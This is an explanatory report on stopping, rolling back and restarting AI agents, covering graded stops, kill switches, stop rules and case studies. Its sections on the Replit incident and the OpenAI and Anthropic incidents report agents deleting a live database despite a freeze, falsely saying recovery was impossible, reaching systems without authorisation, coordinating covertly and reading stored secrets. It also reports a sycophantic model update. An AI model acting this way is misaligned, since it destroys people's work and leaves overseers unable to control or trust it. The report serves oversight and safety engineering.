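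These options are ordered by how much of the agent's activity they end, not by how quickly they work. Removing a credential usually takes effect sooner than a controlled stop, and an overseer can do both.

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework from IBM, proposes a similar series of steps, from limiting the rate of tool calls to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Companies would also state in advance how long a halt may take, how likely it is to succeed and what must be true before the agent resumes. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 also recommends graded steps and divides responsibility for them among three parties. Under this guidance, developers should build controls that the agent can't tamper with, including a way to redirect it without ending the whole job. The company using the agent should decide how serious a problem must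 be to trigger each step, and whoever controls the agent's environment should reverse its effects where necessary. The guidance is a collection of what companies already do or recommend, so it shows wide agreement on graded steps but provides no test of whether they reduce harm.

### Slowing, approving and narrowing

Slowing an agent reduces the harm it can do while someone checks it. If a misbehaving agent damages forty files a minute and each costs $50 to repair, a ten-minute check allows $20,000 of harm. Slowing the agent to four files a minute reduces that to $2,000. If stopping the agent would cost $20,000, the probability of real misbehaviour needed to justify stopping at once then rises from 50 to 91 per cent. Slowing doesn't help if a single action can do most of the harm; for example, an agent limited to one payment a minute can still send the whole balance in its first payment.

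Requiring approval for each action lets a person refuse it, but only if they have time to read the request. At forty files a minute, the employee would have a second and a half for each. People who get many requests in a row tend to approve them without looking, so this step suits an agent that takes a few serious actions an hour.

The software may also let actions past the person. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used programs for building agents fully did what its pause, cancel and time-limit functions implied. Five of the six could hold an action for approval, but if the agent had started two actions at once, all five held only the one awaiting approval and let the other go ahead. When real models were run in one of these programs on tasks that invited simultaneous actions, an action got past the hold in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks,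 the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan's remedy was to route every action through a separate program. This blocked all the failures measured in the study and added about a thousandth of a second to each change, but it can't hold back an action that reaches the outside world by another path.

If an agent's access is narrowed, an overseer doesn't have to judge each action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, which defined the pause, also describes an interruption called "narrow" that lets an agent continue with fewer permissions. Another, called "modify", rewrites an action before it happens, for example by replacing a customer's real account number with a stand-in. An overseer can block or change an action only until the agent's command leaves the company's control. After that, someone has to compensate for the action.

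The main weakness of removing one permission is that the agent may have another way to do the same thing. It may also have passed its access on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical system for controlling agents in which revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those held by helper agents. This blocks more workarounds, but it can also stop helpers whose work was harmless.

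### What machines show about gentle and sudden stops

On the Washington metro's escalators, Perez reports, an ordinary halt used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps gradually to rest within 60 inches, so that riders kept their balance. The emergency stop worked immediately and could throw them forward. But if a rider's sleeve is caught in the steps, moving another 60 inches may cause the injury, so the emergency stop is better even if a few people fall.

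The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. If a robot arm is lifting a car door, a category 0 stop might drop the door. A category 2 stop would hold it in the air, but anyone who came to help would be next to a machine that could still move. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are an abrupt stop, a controlled stop after which its access is removed, and a pause.

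In a chemical plant, a category 0 stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The plant may hold material under pressure or halfway through a reaction that gives off heat. If the pumps that carry the heat away lose power, the reaction can run out of control. Qualified operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order under written procedures. Perez notes that US law allows for this even when a court halts a plant because of imminent danger, so that the halt can proceed "in a safe and orderly manner".

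Operators are only one layer of protection. If a measurement crosses a limit, an automatic system with its own sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if that system fails too. Engineers commonly design the automatic system to move the plant towards safety when the system loses power or signal, which makes an abrupt stop less dangerous.

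A company can do the same for an agent. If the database accepts each customer record completely or not at all, every record will still be in at least one database after the agent is cut off. If the agent's credentials expire every few minutes unless the overseer's system renews them, the agent will lose access when the connection fails instead of continuing unsupervised. Both measures have drawbacks in ordinary use, and the second could halt good work whenever the network failed. But they make an emergency decision much easier, because the overseer can stop the agent quickly without guessing what it was in the middle of.

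The safety system must also be out of reach of whatever it is meant to stop. In 2017, investigators found malicious software that attackers had written to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent could similarly tamper with a stop command stored in files it can edit.

### Why one switch is often not enough

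Stopping the model, its program or its server can leave work running elsewhere. Outside services the agent has used are particularly easy to forget. Suppose the records agent has asked an email service to write to 5,000 customers at midnight. Even if the company successfully cancels the agent's task, revokes its password and ends its program, the messages will still go out because the email service has already accepted the job.

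Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that a stop can appear to succeed while queued jobs, helper agents or passwords created earlier remain active. A cancellation notice shows only that a service received the request, a dead program shows only that one program has ended, and a revoked password shows only that nobody can use that password again. In simulated tests, they scheduled an action and then tried to prevent it. The action still went through when they only cancelled the task, and also when they withdrew the task's authority without telling the service. It failed when the service had instructions to refuse it. They did only a handful of runs, but one example is enough to show that neither of the first two steps guarantees that a scheduled action will be blocked.

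Even the local part of a stop can fail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no command to stop them.

Some of a model's output can also reach the recipient after a request is cancelled. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cancelled requests in 18 trials with a common program for running models, and a total of 170 tokens from the cancelled answers still got through. That is about nine tokens per trial, which is harmless in a chat, but in an agent those tokens could be the end of a command that the harness then carries out.

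An overseer of several agents may also have to close the channel between them. Perez acknowledges that his list of six places to halt a system left out such channels, which mattered in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every sub-task that an agent starts or hands to others. Without such a record, the overseer of a large group of agents would have to search for the work to stop while it continued.

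### The order of action, and what to save first

An overseer wants to stop the harm quickly and also to keep the evidence, which an abrupt stop can erase. Taking away the agent's power before ending its program does both. Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to save useful computing work and not evidence, express the rule as "revoke first, preserve second". For an agent, the order could be:

1. Block new work, so that the program can't start an action, create a helper or obtain a new credential.
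2. Revoke the credentials the agent is using, and tell outside services to refuse its queued jobs as well as new requests.
3. Withdraw any request for approval that is still open. Joshi warns that if one stays on the screen after a stop, a late click on "allow" can run the action.
4. Copy whatever exists only in the running program, then end it.
5. Find out what happened to each piece of work that was on its way when the stop began.

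If the agent could do serious harm in the seconds that copying takes, and the overseer is not sure that the second step closed every route, the overseer has to postpone the copy or give it up. Otherwise, the most valuable things to copy are the agent's instructions, its recent exchanges with the model, the list of its helpers and credentials, and the exact command it last sent. If each command carries a unique number, a service can recognise a repeated command and avoid charging a customer twice. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights and activity data when the government orders a stop. According to Perez, the bill does not specify the order in which companies should take stopping measures.

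At the end, Zhu and Wang allow three answers: the work has stopped, it has not, or nobody can tell. Some outside services offer no way to ask about a job or refuse it, so "nobody can tell" may be the best available answer for them. An overseer should not conclude that the work has stopped just because an hour has passed without signs of activity.

If the model later resumes, someone also has to tell it what actually happened to its actions. A model that wrongly treats a payment as unsent may send it again. Joshi describes a design with separate messages to tell the model that nobody refused an action, that the action did not run, that it did not finish, or that another agent stopped it.

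### Letting the agent stop itself

A stop does the least harm when it comes before the agent has done anything wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to send all their bitcoin to the address in a note, and the note contains two addresses. Stopping to ask which one to use takes a minute of the user's time, while guessing could lose them all their bitcoin.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would quit hazardous tasks. They gave 12 models 144 tasks whose instructions were innocent but left out something important. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the banks, door locks and other tools, and made the situations as hazardous as it could. Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with ordinary instructions, with a sentence saying that it could quit, and with a rule that it must quit if it could not rule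 out harm or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who had not seen the tasks wrote the rule. Qwen3-32B then scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

The rule raised safety by an average of 0.39 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. Results differed greatly between models, as these four show.

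| Model | Tasks it quit under the rule | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.21 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The loss of helpfulness is probably larger than the 0.03 average for all twelve models. The six proprietary models, which did most of the quitting, lost an average of 0.10. The overall average is smaller because helpfulness rose slightly among the open models, most of which rarely quit. More importantly, under the scoring instructions, an agent that rightly quit a risky task earned 2 out of 3 points for helpfulness. Most models averaged about 1 point when they attempted everything, so a justified quit would usually raise the score. Claude 4 Sonnet left nearly three-quarters of its tasks undone, but its helpfulness score barely fell.

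That may have been right, since nearly all the tasks contained a trap. But most office work contains no trap, and the experiment can't show how often the same rule would make an agent abandon a harmless job. The results still give good reason to write a quitting rule for irreversible actions. Newer models may gain less from it, since GPT-5 already scored much better than the others without the rule.

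Quitting also depends on the agent noticing the problem. If the records agent believes its instructions cover the billing files, it will see no reason to quit. The rule reduces how many alarms an overseer has to handle, but it doesn't help with an agent that is confidently wrong or working against its instructions.

### When to go straight to an abrupt stop

A critic could object that trying mild steps first gives a dangerous system more time to do damage. If the employee tried four steps, waited five minutes after each, and none worked, the abrupt stop would come twenty minutes late and the delay would cost another $40,000 in damaged files. A mild step might also alert an agent that someone had noticed what it was doing.

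The delay is a good reason not to escalate one step at a time, and an overseer doesn't have to. *AGENTSAFE* and the Singapore guidance both match the response to the severity of the problem, so an overseer can go straight to the last step. The risk from warning the agent is smaller with current models, most of which comply when they can verify a request to stop, and an overseer who cuts off access from outside need not give any warning. But the Singapore guidance covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It explicitly excludes agents that work as built while effectively pursuing the wrong goals, and a warning would be most dangerous with those agents.

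An overseer should go straight to an abrupt stop in any of these cases:

- The agent's next few actions could do grave harm that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a database.
- The agent is trying to get around a control, or can change the controls or the logs.
- It is gaining access to new systems, and nobody can say which routes it still has.
- The stop would do very little damage, as with a test that staff can run again.

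The exception is an agent that controls something physical. Cutting off an agent that runs a chemical reactor is safe only if an independent system can take over, and the overseer has to start that system before the cutoff or at the same moment.

Some harm happens too fast for a person to choose a response. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving automated overseers permission to stop agents, along with a safe way to resume if the stop was unnecessary. Milder steps are the best to automate, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted area. Isolating the agent first gives a person time to decide whether to end the program.

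### A step for the customer records

The best first step with the agent that is changing billing files is to remove its write access to those files and let it keep moving customer records. The change takes effect within seconds, and the employee can make it before knowing whether the alarm is real.

Suppose the employee thinks there is an even chance that the agent's changes to the billing files are a fault. A check takes ten minutes, and a full stop costs $20,000. Letting the agent continue during the check also costs $20,000 on average, because half the time it does $20,000 of damage and the company has to stop it anyway. Removing the agent's permission to change the files before checking prevents that damage. The company then pays $20,000 for a full stop if the changes are a fault, and perhaps $1,000 for someone to make up to 400 of them late if they are legitimate, for an average of $10,500.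 The average may be lower still, because even if the fault is confirmed, the agent may be able to move the remaining customers correctly without touching the billing files.

If one password covers both kinds of file, the company can't separate them quickly, so the employee should request a pause and revoke the password ten seconds later. If the agent then searches for another password, the employee should revoke all its access and end its program.

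None of these steps affects the 300 files the agent has already altered. The billing system will use them when it sends tonight's invoices, so the employee should also ask whoever runs it to hold that batch.

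## Rolling back and restarting

A rollback can repair the 300 billing files that the agent has changed, if the company has a good earlier copy. The same is true of database records, software and versions of an AI model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lists six ways of intervening in an agent's work, and rollback is the one that deals with changes already made.

Once an effect has left the company's control, only a compensating action is possible, and it usually leaves some of the harm in place.

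| What the agent did | What rollback does | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a file | Restores it, if a good copy exists | None | Loss of legitimate changes made since the copy |
| Gave bad answers after a model update | Brings back the old model | A correction to the people affected | Decisions people made on the bad answers |
| Sent a message | Nothing | A second message | Whatever the recipient did first |
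| Made a payment | Nothing | A refund, or a request for the money back | Bank fees, or a recipient who won't return it |
| Leaked a password | Nothing | A new password | Anything a stranger did with the old one |
| Leaked personal data | Nothing | A warning to the people concerned | Copies that nobody can find |

Even for files, rolling back requires a copy that the agent could not damage. In one of Yan's cases, Gemini CLI deleted a branch of a programmer's code, and the programmer restored it from a copy on another server. In another, Claude Code failed to move some folders and then deleted the originals. The user had no backup and lost five project directories.

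### The steps of a rollback

Suppose the agent began changing billing files at 9:00 this morning, and the company's last full copy dates from 2:00. By noon, staff and customers have made 2,000 legitimate changes to other billing files, and the billing system has sent 20 invoices based on the wrong ones. A sound rollback would go like this:

1. **Stop new changes.** The employee keeps the agent away from the files, holds tonight's invoices and suspends any job that deletes old backups. If the agent could still write to the files, it might spoil them again as soon as someone restored them.
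2. **Establish what ran.** The database's own log gives the 300 files and the time of each change. The agent's summary of its work is not a substitute.
3. **Choose a saved state known to be good.** The 2:00 copy is older than the first wrong change, but someone should still open a few of the files in it.
4. **Restore.** The company saves the damaged versions as evidence, then restores only the 300 files. Restoring the whole database would also wipe out the 2,000 legitimate changes.
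5. **Compensate.** The 20 customers get corrected invoices, and refunds if they have paid too much.
6. **Verify.** Someone compares the restored files with the copy, and the account balances with the bank's records.
7. **Resume.** The billing system can send its invoices again. Whether the agent can go back to work is a separate decision.

Choosing which saved state to restore can be difficult if the damage went unnoticed for a while. Yan describes a Claude Code user whose agent wrote an invisible faulty character into a document. The user noticed days later, after the file had gone into version control and the backups, so restoring from backup brought the fault back. If the damage persists once it appears, the quickest way to find the latest clean copy is to test the middle one and keep halving the range. With 30 nightly copies, this takes at most five tests.

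### How Knight Capital's rollback spread the fault

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how one attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

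The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In late July Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would begin on 1 August, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked.

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. Any order with the setting turned on would therefore make the eighth server send smaller orders endlessly.

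When such orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth flooded the market. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders triggered it there too.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Reverting the software could not undo trades with other firms, so Knight was left with these positions and the loss on them. The SEC does not say when during the 45 minutes staff removed the new code, or how much of the loss came from removing it.

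Removing the newest code was a reasonable guess, because the trouble began on the day the new scheme did and the previous version had run for years without setting off Power Peg. But before that morning, the previous version had never received orders with that setting turned on. The staff restored it while those orders were still arriving. To roll back safely, they would have had to block the new kind of order as well, or try the change on one server and watch what it sent.

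They had also skipped the first step, since the system was still trading. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have been expensive, because this one program handled at least 1 per cent of US share trading. But the fault lost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a very expensive stop would have been worthwhile.

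### OpenAI's return to an older model

OpenAI had a much easier rollback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

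OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

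The change of instructions was useful because it took effect sooner. Without it, some users would have had the unaltered update for another day. OpenAI believes the change removed much of the harm, but gives no measurements.

Relying on the new instructions alone would have been risky, because they would not have removed a tendency that came from training. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed the original instructions for unintended effects and announced that the company had found "an antidote". The original instructions had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. But OpenAI later attributed the problem mainly to training, where several changes had combined badly, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

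OpenAI could restore the old model before it fully understood the cause of the problem, because that model had served the same users a few days earlier. Knight's old software had not been tested recently with the new orders. The model was also easier to roll back than a database, since restoring the old version did not erase anyone's work.

The rollback did not help people who had already acted on the model's encouragement. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any attempt to contact them. They would have been hard to identify among so many users, and nobody knows how many such people there were.

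### The Replit agent's false report

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for his company, SaaStr, with an AI agent from the software firm Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both testing and real business.

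In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that when he asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes this as a manual recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but the evidence that the agent wrongly ruled out a rollback is Lemkin's own account.

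The agent's answer, which SaaStr calls a lie, is at least as likely to have come from ignorance. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documents about backups. A language model that lacks a fact can still produce a confident answer. Either way, Lemkin might have given up on about 2,400 recoverable records if he had believed the agent. He told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

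An overseer should therefore get the list of available backups from the storage system or the company that runs it, and test a restore before anything goes wrong. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and giving the agent access to the documentation.

A working rollback button can still restore less than people expect. According to one version of Replit's guide, rolling back an app does not automatically restore its live database, which must be restored separately. By default, it does not restore the test database either. According to a later version of the documentation, the test database is rolled back with the code, so someone who learned how the button worked a year ago could easily be wrong about it now.

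### When the latest saved state is the wrong one

Many programs save their state at intervals so that an interrupted job can continue from the last save. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, show why the last save may be a bad place to continue from. Suppose an agent saves an approved document as version A, then tries an edit and saves the result as version B, which fails a required check. If a tool then crashes, a system that always restores the latest save will go back to B.

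They compared such a system with one that restored the latest approved version. Four scripted tests involved editing a document or a table. In two of them, B had failed its check, and in the other two, B had passed but a separate rule excluded it.

Another 20 paired tests used real files. The researchers told a language model to rewrite a short approved document and leave out something essential, such as a heading or a citation, and they kept only the rewrites that failed the check. A formatting tool then wrote to the file and appeared to time out, leaving it unclear whether it had finished. Each system restored the version it selected, and a model repaired the result.

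| Tests | System | Started from the approved version | Restored its chosen version exactly | Ended with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scripted | Latest save | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 scripted | Latest approved | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 with files | Latest save | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 with files | Latest approved | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The scores of 0 and 20 are unsurprising because the researchers built each test so that the latest save was unacceptable. The tests can't show how often that happens in practice. Every run ended with a valid file, which is a more useful result because it means an overseer who checked only the finished work could not have told which system had started from a rejected version.

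The starting point may matter even when the result is valid. It did no visible harm in these tests, but the check looked for one exact piece of text, and the repair put that text back. A rejected version of a real document might contain other mistakes that no check covers, or the agent might email it to a customer before repairing it.

A good saved state is also not enough if nobody knows whether the last action, such as a payment, went through. Zhang and Liu gave the system rules about when to continue in a further 18 cases, each run twice. In a third of the cases, the saved state was good but the result of an outside action was unknown, and the system correctly refused to continue in all of them. But it had the facts and rules in advance, while a real overseer would first have to discover that the result was unknown.

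Their system keeps its record of past actions outside the state that a rollback restores. In the billing example, if the company stored its list of refunds in the billing database and then restored the whole database, it would lose the list, and someone might refund the same 20 customers again.

Restarting the whole job avoids resuming from a bad saved state but wastes work. In scripted tests where a job failed at its eighth and last step, starting over took 16 step attempts in all, while continuing from the save before the failure took 9.

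### Conditions for restarting

Before an agent goes back to work, the overseer should understand what caused the misbehaviour, close the route the agent used, and have monitoring that would catch a repeat. OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 shows the danger of skipping these steps, because OpenAI had repaired a server without finding out why its agents were cooperating.

Understanding the cause of an accident includes finding out whether other systems could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for responding to such events only by preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

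It may take months to explain why a model behaved as it did, and some companies will not want to wait. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a compromise. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. The company did not think operational faults were the whole explanation, but it dealt with containment and monitoring first. Reuters reported on 31 August that it had paused outside security tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them once new safeguards were in place. It also paused some of its riskier training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most training had resumed, except in some high-risk environments. Restarting with the cause only partly understood is reasonable if the containment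 would hold even if the model misbehaved again, so the other two conditions then matter more.

To check that a route is closed, someone can attempt the forbidden change with the agent's own credentials and confirm that the database refuses it. They should also try the nearest alternatives, such as a different password or a helper agent.

A monitor's warnings have to reach a person who will act on them. In the roughly 90 minutes before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. One way to test a monitor is to run it on the record of the original incident and check whether it raises the alarm in time, though a monitor that passes may still miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

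OpenAI applied conditions like these after the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Before its largest planned training run, it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored, and OpenAI acknowledges great cost and delay to its research. This is OpenAI's own account of its safeguards and doesn't show how well they work.

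A company with one faulty agent can restart on a smaller scale. It might let the records agent move 100 customer records, without access to the billing files, and check every one. But if a remaining fault affected one record in 200 at random, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the 100 showed it. A trial of 800 records would cut that chance to about 2 per cent. Those 800 are only a fiftieth of the 40,000 still to move, and the company can keep the old database unchanged until someone has checked the trial records.

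## Who decides, by what rule, and how the rule is checked

A company should settle most of the decision to stop an agent before the agent starts work. If an agent is going to migrate records, the employee who will watch it can ask the billing department whether the migration should touch its files, find out what harm a stop would do and agree on who may order one. Once an alarm goes off, the employee has to decide while the agent changes forty files a minute, and the alarm does not show whether the changes are a fault. The employee can also see the harm from a stop, such as a half-finished migration, much more clearly than the damage it prevents.

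A rule written in advance will miss some cases, but experience with other machines suggests that people more often fail to use a stop than apply a rule too rigidly.

### Stops that nobody used

When an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing, the pilot should climb away and try again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that found pilots did this in only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches, even though they had the training, the authority and a written rule. Most of the landings presumably ended safely, and each safe landing gives a pilot a little more reason to ignore the rule next time.

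Some of the decisions outside the 3 per cent may have been right, because some of the limits may be too strict. But the figure still shows that a written rule can fail if a person has to choose to follow it. The industry responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

The riders who passed the trapped man on the Massachusetts escalator needed nobody's permission to press the stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody reached for the button, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Indifference is a poor explanation, since some riders were willing to help. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, especially as news of the man's death had already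 drawn attention to the button. But people probably act faster when they know they are allowed to use a stop control.

Publicity also makes misuse easier. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Under London's railway byelaws, anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. Fines may deter pranks, but a company that punished honest mistakes would also discourage necessary stops, because employees often can't tell in advance which stops will prove needless.

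People who oversee AI systems also become less attentive when the system rarely goes wrong, and they tend to trust it even when it is mistaken. Perez cites a study of forty-one policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies depended on checks people cannot perform.

### Three kinds of rule

A company can leave each decision to the overseer, list the cases that require a stop, or stop the agent by default unless someone disproves the alarm.

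| Rule | When the agent stops | If nobody decides | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case discretion | When the overseer thinks it should | It keeps running | Stopping too late |
| Fixed categories | When its behaviour matches a listed case | It keeps running, unless software applies the list | Missing a danger that nobody listed |
| Default stop | When time runs out and nobody has disproved the alarm | It stops | Stopping needlessly |

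Discretion lets the overseer use facts that no rule-writer could anticipate, such as a colleague's remark that the billing files are part of the job. It works best when the overseer is an expert, has time to think and would bear the consequences of a mistake. On 27 June, OpenAI's expert responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing but still let the run continue.

Fixed categories are quicker to apply and easier to check. Software can cut off an agent that tries to delete the only copy of a database, without anyone weighing the evidence. But people usually build such lists from past incidents, so the lists may not cover the next serious one. Before May 2026, few companies would have thought to list an agent leaving notes for other agents on a package server. OpenAI is now listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

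If the default is to stop the agent, anyone who wants it to keep running has to produce evidence that it should. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that did not become law, would have applied this rule to companion chatbots. If a user showed two credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Waiting for two signs reduces false alarms, but it leaves the chatbot talking to the user after the first sign.

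A company can combine these rules by listing the gravest cases for an immediate stop, applying a default to serious alarms that are hard to interpret, and leaving minor alarms to the overseer.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a default rule for its own research. Its most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page within a short time.

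The rule would probably have helped on 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If the alert had counted as severe and nobody had disproved it, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. On 27 June the result would have depended on what counted as a false alarm. The port sweep was real misbehaviour, so responders could have let the run continue only by wrongly calling the alert false because the sweep seemed harmless. A rule of this kind therefore needs to define a false alarm as one where the activity did not happen or someone had permitted it.

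The rule accepts some needless pauses. Suppose that OpenAI receives 100 severe alerts, of which 5 are real, and that staff clear 76 of the 95 false ones within half an hour without mistakenly clearing a real one. The rule then requires pausing 24 activities, 19 of them needlessly. But the failure to explain an alert is evidence that it is real, so the chance that each remaining alert is real has risen from 5 per cent to 21 per cent.

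If each pause on a real alert prevents $50,000 of harm, the five together prevent $250,000. If each of the 19 needless pauses costs $1,000, they cost $19,000 in total, and the rule is clearly worthwhile. If each costs $20,000, the total is $380,000, and the rule does more harm than good. The rule breaks even when a needless pause costs about $13,000.

The rule also allows some harm from real misbehaviour, because the activity can continue while staff investigate. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, so almost an hour could pass before a pause. In that time, the records agent could change 2,400 billing files, which would cost $120,000 to repair. For an agent that does harm this quickly, it is better to pause first and investigate afterwards.

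Several changes could make the rule too costly:

- **Pauses that affect customers.** OpenAI's rule covers internal research, which staff can usually resume. Pausing a service that hospitals use would be very different.
- **Frequent alarms that are hard to disprove.** Severe alerts were very rare among OpenAI's internal coding agents, but hacking tests are likely to trigger many more. Staff who face a pause every day may start calling alerts false without good evidence.
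- **Deliberate false alarms.** Anyone who can trigger a severe alert can halt the work, including an attacker.
- **Slow restarts.** A pause that should last an hour could last a week if nobody has the authority to end it.

### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

The person who notices a danger often isn't authorized to act on it. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. An office equivalent might be a billing clerk who sees strange figures appear but has no access to the agent.

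After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This division makes sense when an abrupt stop is dangerous. If an AI agent can be paused safely, the company can let any employee pause it, much as the strictest police chase policies let anyone involved call off the chase.

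Restarting should require more authority than pausing, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm, as OpenAI's did in July, while a mistaken pause only loses a little time. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration.

People with the authority to stop an AI system also need a technical means of doing so. Perez examined 35 incidents with agents and other highly autonomous systems and found that 30 lacked the technical means, while the other five lacked the authority. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and the numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that companies should test their stop buttons before debating who may press them. More than one company may have to take part in the test, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Singapore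 guidance that no single company can ensure an agent's safety.

### What the law requires

Most AI rules let companies decide whether to stop a system. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation. The requirements in the other four apply to a service or its use. Under the Californian act, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output. The count excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, which give regulators additional power over driverless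 cars.

None of the seven fully specifies who should coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't provide for stopping a model that is already running.

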